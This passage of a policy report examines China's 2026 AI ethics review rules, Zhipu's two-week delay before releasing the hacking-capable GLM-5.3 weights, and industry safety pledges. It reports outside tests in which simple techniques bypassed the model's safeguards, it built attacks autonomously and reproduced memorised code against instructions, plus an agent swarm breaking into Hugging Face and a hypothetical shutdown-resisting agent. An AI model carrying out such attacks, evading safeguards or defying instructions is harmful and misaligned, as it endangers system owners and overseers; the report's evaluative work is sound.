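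At the start of the project, the application would probably describe a tool for programmers. The risks of its expected use include faulty code and leaked business secrets. A criminal who uses the tool to break into a hospital network is not an expected user, and the final measures, unlike the draft, do not explicitly require the company to consider him.

The controllability criterion doesn't help much either, because it covers whether users can control the model, and here the danger comes from a user who has full control. Logs might help the police trace an attacker who uses the company's own servers, but not one who runs a downloaded copy. The strongest ground for stopping the release would come under human well-being, which includes the general question of whether the benefits justify the risks. A committee with a cybersecurity expert might stop the release on that ground. The measures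 don't require committees to include such an expert, but a committee could call one in as an adviser.

After the engineers' discovery, the project leader has a clear duty to tell the committee promptly that the risks have changed. The committee can then suspend the project. This works only if the engineers see hacking ability as an ethical risk rather than a technical achievement or a matter for the security department.

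The model probably doesn't need a re-examination, because it doesn't combine humans and machines and isn't built to shape public opinion. If the company turns it into an agent that attacks networks without supervision, the third category might apply, because the Chinese entry refers to settings with *anquan* risks, a word that includes security. To avoid the extra review, the company could argue that the entry covers only physical danger.

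### Frontier risks outside the six criteria

Unlike filing, ethics review also covers research and models that a company uses only internally, which is an advantage for frontier safety. A committee can examine a project months before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

That early date is also a problem because the developer of a large model often does not know what the model will be able to do until training is well under way. An application written before then can describe planned tests but not their results. Unless the project leader reports something unexpected, the committee may not review the project again for a year, and by then the company may have released the model and trained its successor.

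The controllability criterion covers part of the risk of losing control through its questions about intervention and emergency plans, but none of the six criteria explicitly includes weapons or cyberattacks. A committee can consider these as threats to life or public order, and a company could include tests for them in its application, but a committee can also cover all six criteria without mentioning them.

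MIIT's advisers have taken a wider view of ethics. In April 2025, a research institute under the ministry published slides, *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, that list loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI and also mention misuse and abuse. MIIT and the science ministry can jointly change the re-examination list at any time, so they could add frontier risks without rewriting the measures. If they added an entry for models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, developers would have to decide whether their models have such abilities.

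### The pilot programme of 2026

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a trial of the new system in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the plan. Each province nominates one or two cities to test the procedures from 1 June to 30 November. The cities build service centres, collect cases of ethical risk, develop more than five standards and help companies form committees. Provincial authorities must conduct at least three expert re-examinations during the trial. MIIT will use the experience when it updates the list of high-risk projects.

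MIIT checks progress every month. Regions that do well can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding. This gives local officials a reason to set up committees quickly, but it may also encourage them to count committees and standards, which are easier to report than decisions to stop risky projects.

Much of what the six criteria mean in practice will depend on the standards. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT and another standards institute plan to write standards on risk assessment, committees, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT is also considering setting up its own service centre, which would review projects under standards CAICT had helped write.

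MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin presented the ministry's work on AI at a press conference on 26 August, according to a Chengdu newspaper report, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). The ministry was by then organising ethics reviews in several cities, Beijing News (2026) reports in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*. This confirms that the pilot has started, but not how many companies have a working committee, whether any committee has refused a project, or whether the authorities have punished anyone. The cities submit their final reports only after the trial ends.

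### Can a committee refuse its own company?

Supporters of the rules emphasise the move from principles to procedure. *China’s trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world*, an opinion article in the state newspaper Global Times, welcomes the pilot as a shift from promoting ethical norms to putting them into practice. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry expert who regards the AI measures as an important refinement of the existing ethics system. Dai argues more specifically that the committees described in the draft make ethics part of how an organisation works by guiding, supervising and training researchers, and that the review criteria then apply ethics at every stage from collecting data to running the finished system.

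There is a reasonable case for the new rules. Most Chinese companies' 2018 and 2019 principles did not require anyone to examine a particular product. Under the new rules, a project leader has to write down the risks, at least five people usually have to discuss them, and someone has to review the project again within a year. Even a weak committee leaves records that an investigator can use after an accident. The rules also give employees an official place to raise concerns about a project.

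The main worry is that companies will produce the documents without changing their decisions. Liu Jurong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, told China Science Daily (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics committees vary greatly in ability and that researchers must follow the approved plan in practice as well as on paper. He was speaking about medicine, where committees have much more experience than in the technology industry. AI companies now need many reviewers who understand both large models and ethics, but few people do. Several articles of the measures cover training, tools and support for small companies, which suggests that regulators recognize the shortage.

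A committee's lack of independence is harder to fix with training. The company appoints the committee, pays its staff and employs most or all of its inside members. The rules require members to withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest, but do not say whether employees have one whenever the company's profits are at stake. They also set no minimum share of outsiders, so a committee of seven could satisfy them with a single outside member. The AI measures require different kinds of expertise at a meeting but do not clearly require an outsider to attend, so four employees could approve a project by themselves.

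Expert re-examination is the main check on such a committee, so the breadth of the Article 26 waiver matters a great deal. The authorities could add another check by publishing the number of projects that committees rejected or suspended, which would not reveal any company's secrets. They could do this once they receive the first annual reports on committees' work under the AI measures, which are due by 31 March 2027.

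## Zhipu: the Seoul pledge and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

Chinese rules do not require specific tests of whether AI models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, so companies that work on these risks do so mainly by choice or because they have promised to. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that calls itself Z.ai outside China, made such a promise in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In August 2026 it announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, had become better than expected at finding and exploiting software flaws, and held back the model's weights for two weeks, citing safety. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company promised with what it did.

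### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024. Its text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu. They made eight numbered commitments. The first four describe a procedure for severe risks:

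1. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and how well its safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It then monitors how close each model comes to a threshold.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights.
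4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. In the extreme case, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The fifth commitment is to keep improving these methods. The sixth, on accountability, requires a company to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five. Under the last two, the company must tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments and explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in assessing its models. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

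The companies also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is the easiest to check, and the others depend on it. If a company publishes its thresholds before it trains a model, outsiders can later see whether it kept to them. Otherwise, the company can decide what counts as intolerable once it knows what the model can do and how much money it might earn.

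The pledge is voluntary and carries no penalties. It also lets each company set its own thresholds and does not list the severe risks, so a company could write a framework that no model would breach. Still, it goes further than China's 2026 ethics measures. It explicitly includes misuse, which was cut from the final text of the measures, and it requires companies to decide in advance when they would stop.

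The Seoul commitments mention model weights only where a company has not released them, and they neither forbid nor discuss publishing weights for anyone to download. Companies that publish weights still have a duty to assess misuse and the effectiveness of safeguards, which are much less effective on a model that users can modify. The commitments also cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company slightly behind its American rivals could argue that its models fall outside this definition. Zhipu would find it difficult to argue this about GLM-5.3, which it advertised as the best model in the world on one cybersecurity test.

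### Three Chinese signatories and no known framework

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* reports that the G7 countries, the European Union, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed the companies with their own declaration. The Chinese government was not among these backers.

It is unclear why no other Chinese developer signed the pledge in May 2024. The organisers may have invited only a few, or others may have been reluctant to publish thresholds at the request of foreign governments. The pledge partly addresses this concern by having each company share sensitive details with its own government, so Zhipu would report to Beijing and not to London or Seoul.

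Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul pledge in February 2025, the month the frameworks were due. By then, both companies and Zhipu had also signed the AIIA's safety commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) presented the Paris summit as an opportunity for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety and security measures.

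OpenAI, Anthropic and other Western signatories have published safety frameworks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI appear not to have done so by December 2026, nearly two years after the deadline, although they may have made similar promises.

Zhipu had an obvious occasion to publish one. It is now listed in Hong Kong, where companies must report on environmental, social and governance matters, and its board approved its first such report, Zhipu (2026), on 27 March 2026. The contents page lists technology ethics, information security and risk control as separate subjects, with about two pages on ethics and about four on information security. No heading refers to frontier safety or the Seoul commitments, although the company may mention them elsewhere in the report.

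Any of the three companies may have an internal framework, or may have given one to the Chinese government. That would be useful, but it would not fulfil the pledge, because the companies promised to publish the framework itself. The exception for sensitive information covers only details of how a company carries out its commitments.

### How GLM-5.3 learned to find software flaws

Zhipu released GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI's tests of the model's safeguards and security had mixed results.

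AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By July, two governments had tested Zhipu's current model and found it close to the frontier in a dangerous field.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Zhipu published with the weights, every improvement came from post-training, which is further training of an existing model on particular kinds of task. Zhipu calls the result an "emergent cyber capability" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected".

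Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The word "emergent", however, suggests that nobody was trying to produce the skill. Both accounts could be true if Zhipu wanted some improvement and got more than it planned for. The speed of the improvement may have surprised the company, but it must have expected the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

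### What Zhipu announced on 14 August

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that one system screens risky requests, another monitors the model's work, and Zhipu had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company wanted these measures to block harmful activity while allowing people to fix bugs, teach cybersecurity and test systems with the owner's permission.

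Zhipu also announced a "trusted access" programme, under which only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. A group of launch partners would get access first, and Zhipu would widen it later.

News reports differ on who could use the model during the two weeks. Axios describes a tiered scheme that gave access only to selected security partners. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available from the first day through Zhipu's coding products and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The most likely explanation is that ordinary customers could write code with a filtered version while partners tested the sensitive functions. If so, Zhipu could sell the service before it released the model for download.

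#### The scores

Zhipu published results from three cybersecurity tests. The table compares them with the scores the company listed for GLM-5.2 and for two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding security flaws and confirming that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
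| ExploitBench | Developing working attacks from real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Attack-development tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Reuters attributes the Fable 5 figures to Mythos 5, a version of the same model that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Several headlines therefore said that a Chinese model had matched or beaten Mythos.

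The evidence for "beaten" is weak. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks, and Zhipu ran the test only once, so a second run could easily reverse the order. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind both American models on the two tests of turning a flaw into a working attack, which is the more worrying skill. The evidence that it improved on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is much stronger. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, and it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks under either time limit. Zhipu adjusted the hours in those limits for the speed at which each model produces text, so they don't match actual elapsed time.

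To prevent cheating on CyberGym, Zhipu removed the version history of the software under test, which could have revealed the answer, and limited the model's internet access to a few essential sites. These steps don't stop a model from recalling code from its training data, a problem that outside testers later found in GLM-5.3.

#### Flaws in real software

Zhipu also tested its models on software that people use. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists its partners as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams: Qi An Xin, Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun, Cloudbreak and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. After experts checked the findings and removed duplicates, Zhipu counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects and rated 1,097 of them medium to high severity. Axios gives the same group a higher severity, describing more than 1,000 vulnerabilities as "critical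 and high".

Zhipu set up a public ledger to track the flaws. At the launch, it had disclosed 53 of them, or about 2 percent, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. This is normal practice because publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers, but it also meant outsiders could check only a small part of the claim.

These trials show what the model can do for a security team. Zhipu published no comparable figures on whether the safeguards stop criminals.

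### The release of the weights

The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 28 August. That was exactly two weeks after the announcement, so Zhipu more or less kept to its schedule, although KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German AI site, says the announced date had passed by then.

GLM-5.3 is not covered by the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Zhipu did use that licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The company may have wanted more legal control over the stronger model, for safety or commercial reasons. Licence terms can discourage a legitimate business from misusing a model, but they are unlikely to deter somebody planning to break into a hospital's computers.

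Hardware is a more practical obstacle. The full model has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running it, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. This excludes many amateurs, but not companies, governments or well-funded criminal groups. Anyone can also rent the necessary machines.

Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month, three modified versions and 37 compressed ones. Some downloads are probably automatic or repeated, so the number of users is lower. Even so, Zhipu could not have recalled the model if it had discovered a problem in September.

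### What outside testers found

Nobody had independently verified Zhipu's cybersecurity results when it announced them, but there was early outside evidence of GLM-5.3's programming ability. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* notes that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

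CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.3's cyber skills after the release and published its assessment on 17 September. According to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the institute found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

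On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as could Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

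Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu and restricts access to Mythos, saying that such models are too dangerous to give to everyone. An independent test is therefore the most useful check on its findings. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the officially released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

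GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 tasks. This is evidence against Zhipu's claim that it had trained the model to reject malicious requests, but does not disprove the claim. Zhipu wanted the model to help with authorised security tests, and a simulated attack may look like one.

Irregular's tests also suggest that high scores for discovering flaws may partly reflect memorised code. Irregular deliberately put flaws into open-source software and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to the answer in roughly 80 percent of the successful attempts it examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it. If memory also helped on CyberGym, Zhipu's score overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so the American scores may also be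 too high.

Together, these tests support Zhipu's main claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at cyber tasks for an open-weight model. They do not confirm the exact scores, and they cast serious doubt on the safeguards Zhipu was supposed to be strengthening during the delay.

### The delay measured against the pledge

#### Was there a threshold?

Zhipu does not appear to have stated beforehand what level of cyber capability it would consider intolerable. The model card gives the test scores and settings, but no level at which Zhipu would have withheld the weights. Without such a threshold, there is no agreed way to interpret the scores of 14 August. The company treated 54.4 percent on ExploitBench as a reason to wait two weeks, but nobody outside Zhipu knows whether it would have released the model without delay at 40 percent or waited longer at 75 percent.

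Zhipu's explanation that the skill grew faster than expected does not excuse this. Companies set thresholds because they cannot predict what training will produce. The commitments also call for companies to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, and the British and American tests of GLM-5.2 had given Zhipu good reason to look closely at its successor.

#### Who decided?

Zhipu announced the delay in the company's name, and none of the reports identify who ordered it. Tang Jie, a co-founder, promoted the model on the social network X, but this is not evidence that he made the decision. Under the sixth commitment, Zhipu should have assigned responsibility for such decisions to somebody, and it may have done so internally. Outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers who built GLM-5.3 also judged whether it was safe enough to release.

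#### Could the answer have been no?

When Zhipu announced the delay, it also gave an approximate release date. The release had to follow Zhipu's security assessments, so the company could have postponed it again if they had gone badly. But Zhipu did not say what results would lead to another delay, and it released the weights on schedule.

The nature of the safeguards makes a refusal seem even less likely. Zhipu's screening and monitoring, like Tencent's and Alibaba's, do not cover downloaded copies. The model's training to refuse malicious tasks is built into the weights, but users can undo it by training the model further. Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after the release.

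Delaying publication from 14 to 28 August probably made the model little safer, because users can remove the safeguards Zhipu worked on during those two weeks. Either the model was still too dangerous to publish on 28 August, or the delay was largely unnecessary. The trusted access programme limits sensitive functions to verified users, but Irregular's tests suggest that the downloadable model will perform offensive tasks for people outside the programme.

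The best argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a head start, because partners could look for serious flaws and begin repairing them before attackers had the same tool. Two weeks is a short time for this, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and Zhipu had more than 2,000 undisclosed flaws on its list. Still, even a short head start helps, and two weeks of trials might also have exposed a more dangerous ability that Zhipu had missed.

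The fourth commitment allows a company to release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold, so a head start alone is not enough. Zhipu could have met this standard and still published the weights by arguing that the benefits to defenders kept the overall risk tolerable and by showing its evidence. It argued that defenders would benefit but published no assessment of whether this kept the overall risk tolerable.

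#### Did an ethics committee take part?

None of the accounts of the delay mention an ethics committee. Like the hypothetical coding model in the discussion of the 2026 ethics measures, GLM-5.3 was a tool for programmers that turned out to be good at hacking. Its project leader should therefore have reported the change in risk to an ethics committee. If Zhipu has one, it may have met in August without telling the public.

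Zhipu's wording suggests that its security staff handled the release. The company spoke of security assessments, vulnerabilities and hardening, and its partners were security companies and university researchers. Its published reasons did not include any of the official ethics criteria, such as fairness or human well-being. Together with the separate headings in its ESG report, this suggests that Zhipu treated the release as a security question and that any ethics review happened elsewhere.

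### Precaution or publicity

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying the release of model weights. He took the delay as evidence that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

Zhipu's announcement supports him to some extent. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Zhipu devoted a large part of it to safety and risk reduction, and that experts consider it rare for a Chinese developer to state its own position on safety. Zhipu also drew attention to the danger of its model's hacking skills. A company that cared only about sales could have published the coding scores, released the weights the same day and left others to discover those skills.

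Under its "Open Source Shield" programme, Zhipu also promised defenders free security audits for selected open-source projects, free use of the model for those projects' developers, and code-checking tools in its own programming product. Defenders need this kind of help. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had prevented them from helping. Small teams without access to a restricted model like Mythos have similar difficulty getting help.

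Attackers benefit from open models too. In the week of the launch, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Whether openness makes software safer overall depends on whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Zhipu's own scores are not enough to determine this. The model scored better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favors defenders, but its exploitation scores improved more.

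There is also a strong case that Zhipu delayed the release for publicity, since the delay made the model sound powerful. Zhipu announced the delay alongside a comparison with Mythos, the best-known model that a company had considered too dangerous for general release, and wrote about expanding access "through a consistent and responsible process". Reuters likened this to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected companies access to Mythos. Other Chinese firms had also compared their systems to Mythos. The security company 360 claimed in June that its own system had reached the same level, also without independent verification.

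The delay probably did Zhipu little harm. If customers could use GLM-5.3 through its coding products from the first day, as My Big Plunge reports, the company could even have gained from being the only one able to offer the model for two weeks.

The delay may also have been aimed at governments. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang Jie argued in July that AI security comes from openness, just as Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. The Trump administration also appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models. A short delay with vetted partners would help Zhipu argue to both governments that a company can release such models responsibly without new restrictions. Permanently withholding the model would have been awkward, since Tang had publicly defended open release only a month earlier.

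Zhipu probably had both precaution and publicity in mind. Commercial motives explain the announcement, the comparison with Mythos and the short timetable well. They explain less well why Zhipu would warn that its model's hacking skills had exceeded what it planned, since this might alarm many customers and regulators. The delay was a real but small precaution, weaker than the American companies' approach. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, whereas Zhipu's restrictions on the weights ended after two weeks.

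Zhipu deserves partial credit for following the Seoul pledge in this release. It assessed the model before releasing the weights, involved named outsiders and published some worrying results. But it had no public threshold, no known decision-maker and no stated condition for refusing release. Zhipu could fix many of these gaps before its next model by publishing the framework it promised for February 2025, with a cyber threshold that applies to open weights.

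## The AI Safety Commitments of China's AI industry alliance

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, have also signed a Chinese pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). So have most of the large Chinese companies that never signed the Seoul text. The AIIA commitments require less than the Seoul commitments of a company that finds its model dangerous, but they cover far more of the industry. The organisation behind them also works for the ministry that oversees AI companies.

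### Who runs the AIIA

*China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) found that the state has more influence over the AIIA than its formal presentation as a company-dominated body suggests. Four government bodies led the group that founded the alliance in October 2017: the state planning commission, the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC. They wanted it to help carry out the national AI development plan. CAICT, MIIT's think tank, now serves as the secretariat. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to a CAICT announcement on Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site.

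In March 2020, 511 of the alliance's 567 named members were companies. State-owned companies and government bodies made up only 9 percent of ordinary members, but 19 percent of board members and nearly half of the vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities, possibly even where companies would prefer something else. Their figures predate the boom in large models, so these shares may have changed. New America's *Translation* (2019) also lists the private companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360 (a security company) among the vice-chairs.

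The alliance can also help companies get funding. The start-up iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018 and received RMB 500,000 in cash, RMB 6 million in research subsidies over three years and a RMB 20 million investment from a state-backed fund. A small company therefore has financial reasons, unrelated to safety, to stay on good terms with the AIIA.

### The Joint Pledge of 2019

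The AIIA published a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline on 31 May 2019, shortly after the Beijing AI Principles came out, and invited comments until the end of June. The pledge was mainly about ethics. Its general provisions called for AI that puts people first, improves their well-being, treats them fairly and avoids harm.

The ethics pledge then set out five principles: safety and controllability, transparency, privacy, clear responsibilities, and diversity. Under the safety principle, companies would assess risks throughout a system's life and make sure people could promptly take over if they were losing control of it. A later article listed safety among the "ethical principles" that companies should learn to measure.

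Under other articles, companies would conduct ethics reviews and help retrain workers whose jobs AI had replaced. The state later made ethics reviews compulsory for some AI projects. Companies would also keep testing their algorithms for discrimination against users based on race, religion, sex or age. Like Megvii's principles, the article on discrimination protected only a system's users. The final text may differ from the draft.

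The Joint Pledge was voluntary but had some influence on the law. Singer writes that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced it and other recommendations in 2019 and 2020, and that this work became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. AIIA pledges may therefore indicate companies' future legal duties.

### The six commitments of December 2024

The 17 companies signed the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT had drafted the text through the alliance. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises:

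1. Safety teams: the company names a leader for AI safety and sets up a specialised team to assess risks. It sets "realistic safety risk baselines", takes appropriate safety measures for open-source projects and manages risks from development through to use.
2. Testing: experts "red-team" each model before it is released or updated, meaning that they attack it to find its weaknesses. For large models, they give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law.
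3. Data security: the company looks for poisoned training data, which an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. It encrypts operational data, controls access to it and prevents the model from leaking business secrets or users' information.
4. Infrastructure security: the company monitors the software and hardware on which its AI runs, regularly tries to break into its own systems, and has an emergency procedure with clear responsibilities.
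5. Transparency: the company discloses how it manages safety and tells the public about a model's abilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks.
6. Frontier research: the company studies risks in new applications, such as AI agents and robots, and shares its findings. It also develops AI that helps to solve pressing social problems.

The first commitment could be the strictest or the weakest of the six, depending on how a company interprets "risk baseline". One company might set a level of hacking ability above which it would not release a model. Another might use the pass rate on harmful-answer tests that it already has to meet for filing. The Chinese text of 2025, which has the same first commitment, calls for baselines that "meet actual needs" (符合实际需求), and each company judges its own needs.

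The testing commitment focuses on fields in which companies hope to sell AI. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would do badly on such tests, but one that gives accurate advice on making a nerve agent might do well, because red-teamers are allowed but not required to ask about weapons.

Most of the detail in the pledge concerns protection against attackers and leaks. None of the six commitments mentions political content, or illegal content of any kind. Alex Colville infers that "safety" in the pledge means what it means in the generative AI standard, where political content comes first. The signatories may interpret it that way in practice, but the text reads more like a cybersecurity policy than a censorship rule.

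#### Bias and loss of control in one clause

Under the sixth commitment, companies pledge to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and robots. It is the only one of the six that mentions either unfair treatment or loss of control. It lists both as *anquan* risks, so in principle one research team could handle both.

The sixth commitment offers less on fairness than the 2019 Joint Pledge, in which the AIIA asked companies to test their algorithms continually for discrimination. The 2024 commitment treats discrimination only as a research topic, and only in new applications. A bank's loan software could therefore be unfair to applicants without falling under it.

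The commitments also call for research on loss of control but set no rule about it. If a company found that its agent resisted shutdown, it could keep the research commitment by studying the problem and publishing the result. The first commitment would require the company to have some process for reducing the risk, but the company could decide for itself whether that process was good enough.

### The first signatories

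The first 17 signatories include most of China's best-known AI developers:

- Internet and payment companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- Telecommunications companies: China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and the equipment maker Huawei
- Start-ups that develop large models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- Older AI specialists: SenseTime, Megvii, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses
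- Security: 360

Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. The companies that signed it have very different risks. China Mobile mostly has to keep a network running and protect customers' data, whereas DeepSeek develops powerful models that anyone can download. The promises may be general partly because they have to suit both companies.

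Megvii and SenseTime could sign the commitments without changing their most disputed business, because the commitments do not restrict whom a company sells to or what customers use its products for. A face-recognition system for the police could have secure servers, clean training data and accurate documentation, and still help the police single out an ethnic group.

It is unclear how much of ByteDance the pledge covers. The signatory is Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the cloud company that sells access to ByteDance's models, while a separate division, Seed, builds them. ByteDance may regard the pledge as covering the whole group. If it does not, the pledge excludes the division that trains the models.

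Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, is the most obvious absentee. Singer names it and DeepSeek as Chinese developers whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. Five more companies, but not Moonshot, had signed by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecommunications company ZTE. It is unclear whether Moonshot declined, was never invited or saw no benefit in joining.

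### The AIIA and Seoul texts compared

The table sets the AIIA commitments of 2024 beside the Seoul commitments, clause by clause.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named leader and a specialised safety team | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update | Red-teaming; risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, before and during training |
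| Focus of the tests | Reasoning, decision-making and reliability in important industries | Severe risks, including foreseeable misuse |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines; no stated thresholds | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with specific examples |
| A model that is too dangerous | Processes for identifying and reducing risks; no promise to halt | No development or deployment in the extreme case |
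| Data | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | No comparable detail |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, break-in tests and emergency procedures | Protection of unreleased weights as one possible safeguard |
| Open source | Appropriate safety measures | Nothing on publishing weights |
| Transparency | Safety measures, abilities, limitations and risks | The same subjects, plus a published safety framework |
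| Outside scrutiny | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" | An explanation of the part outsiders play in assessing models |
| Research | Risks of new applications, including bias and uncontrollable elements | Risks of large models |
| Deadline | None in the text | Safety framework due by February 2025 |

The AIIA text promises red-teaming but does not say what threats the testers should look for, so Singer is too generous in writing that both texts promise red-teaming to identify severe threats.

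Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 helps show how the AIIA and Seoul commitments differ, because the company had signed both. Zhipu can reasonably argue that its tests, warnings and safeguards satisfied the AIIA commitments, but it appears to have set no public threshold of the kind Seoul requires. A critic could reply that safeguards users can remove are not "appropriate" for an open model, but the AIIA text does not settle the question.

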